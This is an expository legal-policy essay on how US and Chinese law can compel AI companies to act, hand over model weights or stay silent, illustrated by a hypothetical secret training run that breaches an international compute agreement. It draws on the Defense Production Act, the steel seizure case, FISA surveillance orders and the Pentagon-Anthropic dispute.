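# How the United States and China can compel private AI companies to serve the state

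## What it means for a state to compel an AI company

A compulsion power is a legal authority that lets a government require a private company to act, hand something over or stay silent. In wars and emergencies, governments have used these powers to ration metals and to make companies fill military orders first. In police and intelligence work, they use them to demand records, and sometimes to forbid the company to mention the demand. Since 2023 the United States has used or threatened to use such powers on companies that build large AI models, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence agencies when asked. These powers matter for international agreements about AI because a government that promises to keep its companies within agreed limits may also have the legal means to order a company to exceed them.

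### A forbidden training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under Article IV, each party promises not to carry out training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a computation), and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. Suppose the United States and China have joined an agreement like this one, and one of the two governments then orders a company on its territory to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and to tell no one.

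A training run is the computation that creates or changes a model. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, or train it to behave differently, without help from the company that made it.

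The computation takes place on a cluster, a group of specialized AI chips that work together on one job. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of measure. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would take a little over two days. The run in the example would take 10,000 H100s about twelve days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect clusters only down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s.

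The training run in this example would be ordinary and would not take long. It would be about as large as the one that produced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. But it would have to be secret, because the draft agreement requires governments to report even runs a hundredth the size of the banned ones before they start, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve those runs in writing at the site. The government would therefore need the company to do the work and keep it secret.

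### Six kinds of demand

The word "compel" covers demands that differ considerably in how much they burden a company and how firm their legal basis is.

| Demand | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|
| Give information | Report the size of each planned training run and the results of safety tests |
| Serve the state first | Process the military's requests on the computing cluster before those of other customers |
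| Accept unwanted work | Put research staff on a weapons project that the company has declined |
| Change a product | Retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests |
| Keep silent | Tell nobody, including the users concerned, that an agency has demanded user data |
| Surrender property | Hand over a copy of the model weights, or the cluster itself |

An American president would probably look first to the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. How much the act allows depends on which kind of demand in the table the government makes. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) regards the power to demand priority, which gets the government the same product as everyone else but sooner, as well established. He finds the power to force new work on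 a company largely untested. The government has already used the act to demand information from AI companies. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, describes how the Biden administration used it to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

The demand to change a product is the hardest to classify, because a developer can restrict the use of its model in two places. It can write a limit into the customer's contract, or it can train the model to refuse. Removing the contract clause would leave the model's weights unchanged, and Rozenshtein considers it an open dispute whether the government would then be buying the same product on new terms or a product the company has never sold. He thinks retraining looks much more like a new product. The closest court dispute dates from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write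 software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because the FBI was relying on a procedural statute that gave it no express power to compel production. But in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the attorney Joel Dodge points out that no administration had used the act to force a company to make a product it considers unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

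Mondaq's legal commentary *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* extends the argument about retraining, claiming that safety limits shape how the whole model behaves, so removing them yields an unpredictable and "fundamentally different system". The premise is a fair description of how training works. The conclusion is less secure, since the same commentary mentions that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already made a version with fewer restrictions for national security customers. Developers can evidently loosen a model when they want to, though whether a government may compel them to do so is a separate question.

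An AI company can surrender its model weights and still keep them, because a government can simply copy them. The company still has everything it had before and customers notice nothing, whereas seizing a steel mill deprives its owner of it in plain view. China's intelligence law appears to allow such copying. Article 16 lets intelligence officers "read or collect relevant files, materials or items", according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. That wording is broad, though whether weights count as relevant files would depend on the case.

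A government can combine these demands. The order in the example requires the company to accept the work, put it ahead of paying customers on its cluster, and stay silent. The company would probably then have to hand over the finished weights. A company that defeats one demand may still have to meet another. If a court struck down the order to train but let the state take the existing weights and the chips, the state could try to do the work with its own staff.

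### Why penalties restrain a company, and when they stop

Rules for companies rest on the expectation that a breach will cost more than it brings in. Say that a company would gain G from a forbidden training run, that outsiders would discover it with probability p, and that discovery would cost F in fines, D in damages to people who sue, and C in lost customers. A company that cares only about money will obey as long as

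p × (F + D + C) > G.

Staff matter mainly through their effect on p. A regulator cannot watch every cluster, but the people who work on a run know what it is. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reviews earlier whistleblowing. In at least 90 percent of the cases, the whistleblower was an employee of the organization at fault. At least 87 percent appeared to act partly from moral motives. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and only 13 percent had sought anonymity. The review covers only people who came forward, so its figures don't show how many others kept quiet. American law may also do little to encourage staff to speak up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protection is generally weaker in private companies, where most of the large models come from, than in public service.

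When the state orders the run, the fine F depends on a regulator who answers to the same government, or who never learns of the run. A statute can also remove liability for damages. Under section 4557 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Defense Production Act's immunity clause, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Section 1885a of the same title similarly protects those who help intelligence agencies. It requires courts to dismiss a civil suit if the attorney general certifies that the help falls into one of several categories, including assistance under an order of the foreign intelligence court.

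Customers can punish a company only for what they hear about, and the state may control disclosure too. A nondisclosure order forbids the company to reveal the demand. Another section of the U.S. Code bars individual American states from investigating an electronic communication provider's alleged assistance to intelligence agencies, or from requiring anyone to disclose it. These restrictions reduce both p and C.

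Meanwhile the government adds a cost on the other side, the penalty R for refusing, which under the DPA can be criminal. With fines and damages gone, the company has a financial reason to carry out the forbidden run whenever

G + R > p × C.

A heavy enough penalty for refusal can compel a company even if it gains nothing from the run itself (G = 0). Raising the fine for breaking the AI agreement has no effect if the authority that would collect the fine is the one that ordered the run.

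Some of the old deterrents remain. An American immunity clause does not bind a foreign court or regulator, and a developer with many customers abroad could lose a great deal if the run became public. Companies also do not always choose the most profitable option. Copp and Duncan reported in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that Anthropic was prepared to give up a $200 million Pentagon contract over two limits on the use of its model.

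The risk of exposure by staff is probably the deterrent that a state finds hardest to remove. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors listed in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 and 199 authors on the paper on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. A secret training run could use fewer people, but is unlikely to manage with only a handful. However, a government can act against a whistleblower in ways that an employer cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the possibility that a state under inspection would block or alter whistleblowers' messages and retaliate against them. The draft agreement tries to address this danger by voiding contracts that forbid disclosure, banning retaliation and offering asylum. But the government that gave the order would have to enforce the ban on retaliation at home, and asylum depends on another government and on the employee getting out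 of the country.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states as the primary threat to compliance. Yet only five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protection for whistleblowers.

### Duty, pressure and incentive

Outsiders usually learn that a company cooperated with its government, but seldom why. It may have had a legal duty, meaning that a law or an order required the act and set consequences for refusing. It may have faced informal pressure, where no law required the act but officials threatened to hurt the company in some other way. Or it may have had a commercial incentive and simply wanted the business. A useful test is what would have happened if the company had refused. A company that defies an order risks prosecution but can contest the order in court. A company threatened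 in a meeting may have no formal decision to challenge, and one that turns down a contract loses only the revenue.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 shows how these overlap. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel the company's contract, to invoke the DPA, and to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favor of the designation and a government-wide ban. If so, Anthropic came under severe pressure without ever receiving a DPA order. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but it is unclear from this alone whether they feared the same treatment or liked the contracts. As Rozenshtein observes,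 Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change behavior.

Later events in 2026 are no easier to classify as compulsion or incentive. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described companies working with the White House on secret safety measures while pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, which looks mostly like incentive. When the White House unveiled an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, a senior defense official promised to use export controls and other executive tools on companies that did not cooperate, so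 a company that joins a voluntary scheme after hearing this is not making a purely commercial choice.

Some arrangements fit none of the three labels cleanly. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written in October, describes a de facto licensing system for AI models whose framework the administration had not published. Without the text, outsiders cannot establish which models the system covers or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. Evidence about China is similarly uncertain, but the general duty to assist is written into law there, so observers may credit the law even when a company cooperated because it wanted the state as a customer.

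### Why the United States and China

Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are based in the United States or China. The two countries are less evenly matched in hardware. The count that Koopmanschap and Barten use attributed 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or between 5 and 6 percent, though many chips have no known owner and China's true share may be higher. The reasons for comparing the two countries are where the developers are based and what each government can legally make them do.

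Both governments would also have to police any serious agreement. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, they are the founding members of the executive council, which must unanimously approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site. A government that had ordered a domestic developer to carry out a forbidden run could therefore veto the inspection.

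## 1950 to 2020: how the Defense Production Act works and how it was used

The American government would need a statute to support an order for the forbidden training run, and the Defense Production Act is the obvious candidate. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. Schadlow writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the aim was to let the US military replenish its forces quickly. Carmakers and builders were buying the same steel, copper and aluminum as the army's suppliers, and a manufacturer that filled the army's orders first risked a lawsuit from its regular customers.

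The act originally had seven titles. Title I let the president put defense orders first and ration materials, Title II let him requisition property, and Title III let him finance new production. Titles IV, V and VI dealt with prices and wages, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate credit. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions. Congress let Titles II, IV, V and VI lapse in 1953, and only I, III and VII remain.

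The loss of Title II matters most for an AI company. Title II let the president take equipment and supplies needed for national defense in exchange for compensating the owner. Today's act lets the government direct how a company uses its computing cluster but gives it no general power to take the cluster.

Most of the Act's remaining provisions expire unless Congress renews them, but section 707, the immunity clause, is permanent. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, by the Congressional Research Service (2025), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent gaps, in 1990–91 and in the autumn of 2025. An earlier edition adds that Congress later covered the first gap retroactively. An order issued during a gap could therefore gain legal force later, although the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would probably protect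 a company that had ignored the order from prosecution.

### The steel seizure

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief, not on a statute. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

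Truman could have tried to use the DPA or the Selective Service Act of 1948, which both allowed seizure under certain conditions. But the government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and it considered the DPA procedure too slow for the crisis. The Court struck down Truman's order. Title II of the DPA, which contained the act's seizure provisions, expired a year later because Congress did not renew it. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, an article from Marine Corps University with the same title as the congressional report, wrongly describes the Court as having struck down those provisions.

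Judges now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies what Congress has decided. An order to an AI company belongs in the strongest group only if the DPA authorizes that demand. A president who orders more than the DPA allows is in the same position as Truman, so lawyers argue closely about the wording of a few clauses.

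### From the president to a purchase order

Section 101, which opens Title I (50 U.S.C. § 4511), lets the president act where he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". This wording gives a court little to measure an order against, and Congress has repeatedly broadened the definition of national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

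Presidents rarely handle these orders themselves. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, describes how they delegate them in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021). An executive order that President Obama signed in 2012 gives the power to six cabinet secretaries. Five of them cover energy, food, health, civil transportation and water, and the commerce secretary covers most other resources, probably including AI chips and models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules for Title I, and allows four other agencies, including the Defense Department, to place orders. Before an agency can use the power for a program, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense.

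That determination covers a whole program. Once it exists, officials can attach a priority rating to one purchase after another, and Baker puts the Defense Department's use at about 300,000 contracts a year. A rated order is usually an ordinary purchase order with a few additional lines. The Code of Federal Regulations, in its text of May 2025, requires four elements:

- a priority rating and a symbol for the program, such as DO-A7 for defense electronics;
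- a delivery date, for which "as soon as possible" does not qualify;
- the signature of someone authorized to place the order;
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the rules.

The two ratings are DO and DX. A DO order takes priority over all unrated work, and a DX order takes priority over both but needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. A company must move its other customers back only if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the order can shorten this to as little as six hours if the disaster has already happened, or twelve if it is imminent. The Commerce Department amended this part of the regulations again in July 2026, so some details may have changed.

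Suppose the Defense Department sent a DX order for the training run in the example to a company with 10,000 H100s. If the company took the full ten working days to accept and then started immediately, it would finish the run less than four weeks after the order arrived.

A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating to buy what it needs from its suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. A firm building a navigation system under a DO-A3 order, for instance, must place DO-A3 orders for the semiconductors. This makes secrecy harder, because each supplier learns that some rated program exists. A training run on chips the company already owns would alert far fewer suppliers than building a new cluster. The ordering rules do not forbid a company to disclose a rated order, so the government would have to require secrecy by other means, such as the laws on classified information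 or a clause in the contract.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* makes willful violation a crime. The Energy Department's parallel rule, which FindLaw reproduces, puts the DPA's maximum penalty at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is less than a third of the 2025 price of one H100, so it would hardly influence a large developer, though the prison term might influence its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defies the court faces contempt penalties that can grow until it complies. Most of the pressure that the previous section called R therefore comes from the threat of prison and the injunction.

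### Grounds for refusing

The rules require a company to reject an order in some cases. For example, it must reject an order if it can't meet the delivery date, but it must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It can't reject an order because it conflicts with ordinary customers' orders. The rules also list five grounds on which a company may choose to refuse.

| Ground for refusal | How an AI company might use it |
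|---|---|
| The buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment | Cite usage rules that apply to every customer |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | Argue that it sells access to models, not training runs to order |
| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | Keep back an unreleased model, or a cluster that it has never rented out |
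| A buyer other than the US government makes the item itself | Turn away a defense contractor that trains similar models |
| Acceptance would violate another Commerce order under the DPA or related statutes | Cite an earlier order that reserved the same chips |

The third ground may be the most useful to a frontier developer, which often keeps its best clusters for its own research. It gives much less protection to a cloud company that rents out chips every day. A developer that has sold even a little of an item must accept rated orders for it, up to the quantity or share of output it sold in the past two years.

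All five grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove them in a particular case. The company would then have to rely on the statute itself. It could ask Commerce for an exception or file an appeal, and federal district courts can hear disputes under section 706.

None of the five grounds covers an order that would breach an international agreement. The closest provision in the rules bars anyone from using a rated order to obtain items for developing chemical or biological weapons unless the president or the secretary of defense has authorized the work. The United States has joined treaties banning both kinds of weapon, but the clause requires only a more senior official's approval. The ordering rules contain no similar clause for AI.

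Section 101 of the Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, so an official can direct a company but can't use a rated order to make a researcher work for it. If enough of the people who know how to run a large training job resign, the company may be unable to fill the order by the required date, in which case it must reject the order.

### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Section 101 gives the president three separate powers. He can require a company to perform one contract before another (priority). He can require it to take a contract it doesn't want (compelled acceptance). And he can distribute materials, services and facilities (allocation). Lawyers disagree about how far compelled acceptance and allocation go.

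Baker thinks the act can be read either way on whether a company must accept an entirely new contract. It first gives priority to "performance under contracts or orders", and the word "under" suggests that a contract already exists. Later in the same sentence, it lets the president require acceptance by "any persons he finds to be capable of their performance". Baker has stronger doubts about whether a company must accept orders for products it does not ordinarily make. He argues that if Congress wanted that result, it should have written it clearly. Government websites give the broader reading, but the regulation supports both, since it makes acceptance mandatory and then allows refusal for "an item not supplied".

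The government's best argument probably rests on the word "capable". A company may be capable of making something it has never sold, and Congress could have limited the power to "any persons who ordinarily supply the item". Rozenshtein also notes that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which might cover work on an AI model. But the statute requires acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which fits a power to keep companies from avoiding defense orders better than a power to choose what they invent. Baker's narrower reading seems more natural for a product that would need new research, but it is weaker for a training run that differs from the company's usual ones only in size or data.

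The government has used the act to force sales outside defense. During the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, it made suppliers keep selling natural gas to a utility that they feared could not pay. The suppliers already sold gas, so the episode doesn't answer Baker's question. Senator Phil Gramm later called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", as quoted by the National Taxpayers Union.

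The allocation power has the broadest wording. The president may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not set out detailed modern procedures until its *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). Officials can now use set-asides to make a company reserve capacity for rated orders, directives to make it do or stop doing something, and allotments to cap the quantity of a material for a given use. Applied to AI, a set-aside could reserve a cluster for the military, and an allotment could, in theory, hold companies to a computing limit in an AI agreement.

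Under Section 101(b), the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that he can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. Baker applies them only to control of the civilian market, and the statute's wording supports him. On his reading, an official can order one company to train one model without showing that anything is scarce.

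The executive branch appears to have rarely used allocation between the Korean War and 2021. Baker (2021) identified only the designation of airliners for use in an emergency, though the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also used the power in April 2020 to keep respirators, surgical masks and gloves from leaving the country. The government used it again in 2026. President Trump determined on July 30 that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential, and a week later the Bureau of Industry and Security published an allocation order for black mass (shredded battery scrap) and tungsten scrap (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026). From August 27, 2026 to August 27, 2027, American sellers of these materials must allocate all their monthly sales to US buyers unless they obtain an authorization, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste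 and Scrap* (2026).

This order shows that the government can use allocation without buying anything. Private owners keep the scrap, but the order restricts whom they may sell it to. A similar order for AI could require a cloud company to rent its chips only to American customers. An order to build a particular model would go well beyond this precedent.

### Information and money

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the government demand information that it considers necessary or appropriate to administer the act. It can issue subpoenas and gain access to records and facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security mostly surveys whole industries with questionnaires that may ask about research, suppliers, customers, finances and business strategy. It published an assessment of American artificial intelligence in 1994. Baker considers section 705 clearly written and strong, and thinks it could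 matter as much for AI as Title I. President George H. W. Bush warned in 1992 that in peacetime the power could intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses. The Biden administration used it to require companies to report on AI training.

Companies can ask the government to keep their answers confidential, and in practice the bureau does so for every survey. This protects their secrets from publication, but it is not a nondisclosure order, so a company seems free to tell the public about a survey. Confidentiality is a drawback for an AI agreement, because Washington could learn through section 705 that a company was planning a training run that the agreement forbids, and other governments would not necessarily hear of it.

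Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020. Title III does not compel companies, because they can decline the money, though a company that comes to depend on it may find it harder to refuse the government. Section 708 protects competitors from antitrust law when they cooperate under government supervision. In August 2020, FEMA used it to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies.

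### Immunity and the Agent Orange suppliers

The immunity clause, section 707, plainly covers a manufacturer that delivers late to an airline because it filled air force orders first. A federal appeals court ruled on almost exactly that situation in 1976, in Eastern Air Lines' lawsuit against McDonnell Douglas over late aircraft. The court held that military priorities during the Vietnam War could excuse the delays, even though officials had often made informal requests rather than issuing formal orders.

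Liability for injuries to other people is a harder question. Agent Orange was a herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam in the 1960s. Chemical companies made it to military specifications under contracts backed by the DPA. Veterans later sued the companies over illnesses they attributed to dioxin, a toxic contaminant in the herbicide, and the companies settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, then sued the government to recover their share of the settlement and their legal costs. They argued that a company forced to make a product to the government's design should not have to pay for the harm the product causes.

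The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that section 707 gives a company a defense against liability but contains no promise to reimburse it if it pays anyway. The Court also found no unwritten promise in the contracts, partly because federal law generally forbids officials to commit the government to open-ended payments. Justices Breyer and O'Connor dissented.

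The Court saw no need to decide whether the section 707 defense protects a company only against customers whose orders it delays, as the government had argued. Baker partly agrees with the government. He thinks the clause does not cover tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury, because it never mentions torts and courts expect Congress to be explicit when it overrides state tort law. His reading is somewhat hard to reconcile with the text, which covers damages for "any act or failure to act" that results even indirectly from compliance. After *Hercules*, though, a cautious company would not rely on the broader reading of the clause.

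An AI company that trained a dangerous model under a DPA order might therefore still have to defend itself against the people the model harmed, so the immunity clause may remove less of D, the damages in the previous section, than its wording suggests. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. This gives a compelled company a reason to put its safety objections in writing. Before starting work, it could also ask for an express promise of reimbursement, which Congress allows agencies to give for some defense contracts.

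### The pandemic orders of 2020

In early 2020, Covid-19 left American hospitals short of ventilators and masks. On March 27, President Trump told the health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. GM had never sold a ventilator, so this looked like the case Baker had doubts about.

But GM was already working with Ventec, a small ventilator manufacturer, to build Ventec's design at a GM plant in Indiana. In April the Department of Health and Human Services announced a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators. The order may have hurried the negotiations or changed the terms, but it did not force an unwilling company into a new business. GM never challenged it in court, so no judge had to decide whether the act allows that. Ford also partnered with a company that already made medical devices.

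In early April Trump directed officials to use the act to obtain respirator masks from 3M, and the administration also asked the company to stop exporting them to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, warning of the humanitarian consequences of cutting off hospitals there. A few days later it reached an agreement with the administration to import more than 160 million masks from its factories in China while continuing those exports. Its freedom to speak about the demand probably helped, since the Canadian government was also protesting. A developer under a nondisclosure order could not have gathered support this way.

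Baker criticizes the government for using the act too little and too haphazardly in these months. In the second half of 2020, it issued eighteen priority ratings to steer raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. He credits the Biden administration with prioritizing particular contracts and consulting companies to achieve much of what allocation could have done. This worked partly because everyone knew the stronger powers existed.

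In April 2020, as infections spread through slaughterhouses and plants closed, Trump invoked the DPA to keep meat production going. Baker asks whether such an order could override health and safety rules that would otherwise close a plant. He notes that Congress usually writes "notwithstanding any other law" when it wants one law to prevail over others, and the allocation clause has no such words. He expects that the government might still claim in an emergency that its order overrides other laws. If Congress wrote the limits of an AI agreement into a statute, his reasoning would favor a company that refused an order to exceed them. The company would have much less to cite if the agreement were only a promise between governments.

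No one has tested most of these questions in court. Baker finds surprisingly little litigation over the act, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Rozenshtein expects that a company resisting today would comply under protest, to avoid prosecution, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can do so within days, but that would leave little time to stop a twelve-day training run before it finished. A ruling a month later could not undo the training, and the government might already have a copy of the weights.

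### Whether the government can still seize a plant

The requisition power in the DPA is gone, but section 18 of the Selective Service Act, now section 3816 of title 50, still allows seizure. The president can order articles or materials for the armed forces from any company with a plant, mine or other facility capable of producing them. If the company refuses, or fails to deliver on time or at a reasonable price, he can take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it. The government must pay the owner fair compensation. Willful refusal is a felony, with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

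Agencies still treat the section as in force. Commerce's regulations rely on it alongside the DPA, and the *Transportation Priorities and Allocation System* in the Code of Federal Regulations cites it as authority, together with an older wartime procurement statute. These rules concern priority, so they don't show that any official is preparing to seize anything, but the seizure clause is in the same section and Congress has not repealed it.

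The section is poorly suited to AI companies. It covers only goods whose procurement Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. A data center could well count as a facility, but training a model looks like a service, and it is uncertain whether the finished weights are an "article". The government would also get the building and its chips without the staff who know how to use them, unless those people agreed to stay.

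A seizure under section 18 would still have a stronger legal basis than Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Truman took the mills without first placing orders under section 18 and waiting for the companies to refuse. A president who followed those steps would be acting with the authority of Congress, and the company's lawyers would have to argue that Congress did not mean the law to cover AI models.

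## 2001 to 2026: secret orders to American technology companies

American surveillance law usually prevents companies from objecting publicly to the government's demands, an option 3M had when the government demanded masks in 2020. Two of the government's main tools for getting information from telephone and internet companies are national security letters and directives under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law on spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Congress made the letters much easier to issue in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, and added section 702 in 2008.

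| | National security letter | Section 702 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A senior FBI official | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence |
| What it obtains from a communications company | Subscriber details and billing records, but not the content of messages | Calls, emails and other messages of foreigners believed to be abroad |
| Court approval beforehand | None | A secret court approves general rules once a year, but not individual targets |
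| Where the company can object | An ordinary federal court | The same secret court |
| Secrecy | The FBI decides letter by letter | Every directive requires it |

### Letters from the FBI

The FBI can attach a nondisclosure order to a national security letter by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy. The company may still tell its lawyer and the employees it needs to comply, though the statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets the FBI ask for those employees' names. Anyone who violates the order with intent to obstruct an investigation faces up to five years in prison.

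Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter from the FBI in 2004 and sued under the name John Doe. The FBI eventually dropped its request for records but still barred him from discussing the letter. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that the government must justify such nondisclosure orders to a judge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2009), the judge then heard the government's evidence without Merrill's side present and kept the order in force, but allowed Merrill an unclassified summary. Merrill could not identify himself publicly until 2010, and the last restrictions ended in 2015.

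In 2013 another federal court found the letters and their secrecy rules unconstitutional but suspended its order during the appeal, according to the 2014 edition of the same report. A presidential review group wanted a judge to approve each letter in advance. Congress made a smaller change in 2015, revising how courts review nondisclosure orders and, according to a later edition, letting companies publish the extent of the demands they receive. A company that wants a review now need only notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to order silence, according to the law's text at FindLaw. An appeals court upheld the amended law in 2017.

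### Directives under section 702

Section 702 lets the government collect messages from many targets under a single court approval. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification with their procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret and hears only the government, can approve the certification for up to a year. Officials can then direct communications companies to help, and can add targets without going back to the court.

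A company can ask the court to change or cancel a directive, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants to restrict section 702, told Michigan Public (2026) that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge. The loser can appeal to a special court of review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) says companies that don't comply face fines of $250,000 a day or more. That figure seems to come from the Yahoo case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) says only that the court can hold a disobedient company in contempt.

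### Yahoo's challenge

Yahoo's dispute arose under the Protect America Act, a temporary law from August 2007 that section 702 later replaced. Officials served directives on Yahoo on November 8, 2007, and the company refused to comply the same day. *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (Olsen, 2014), a Justice Department official's sworn statement that stayed secret for six years, includes the refusal letter as an attachment. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, objected that the directives could expose Americans to surveillance without a warrant, and that the court would review the government's procedures only for "clear error", possibly after the surveillance had begun.

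He also objected that Yahoo could face costly lawsuits. A directive could last a year and so outlast the act's immunity clause, which would expire in February 2008, and customers were already suing telephone companies over earlier surveillance. A court order would come with its own immunity, so Yahoo would be better protected even if it lost the case.

On November 21 the government asked the secret court to compel Yahoo. It gave the judge classified evidence that Yahoo's lawyers could not see. During the case it also changed the certifications behind the directives, "inexplicably" according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2014). The Protect America Act expired on February 16, 2008, and Yahoo argued that the court could no longer enforce the directives. The judge rejected this argument on April 25 because Congress had kept existing directives in force,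 and he saw no reason why it would have done so while removing the means to enforce them. He accepted that Yahoo could defend its customers' constitutional rights but ruled that foreign intelligence collection of this kind did not need a warrant.

Yahoo's lawyers had to wait four days to read the ruling. In ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), they recall that they could not take notes, and that they received a copy only on May 5, the day the government demanded an answer. Yahoo appealed and declined to start until the court had decided whether to suspend its order. The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo still held out for another 24 hours. After n weeks, the total would have been

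$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1).

That comes to about $26 million after four weeks, $446 million after eight and $7.2 billion after twelve. The NZ Herald pointed out that the last figure is roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. The Justice Department later defended the request by saying Yahoo had already lost in court and was disobeying an order.

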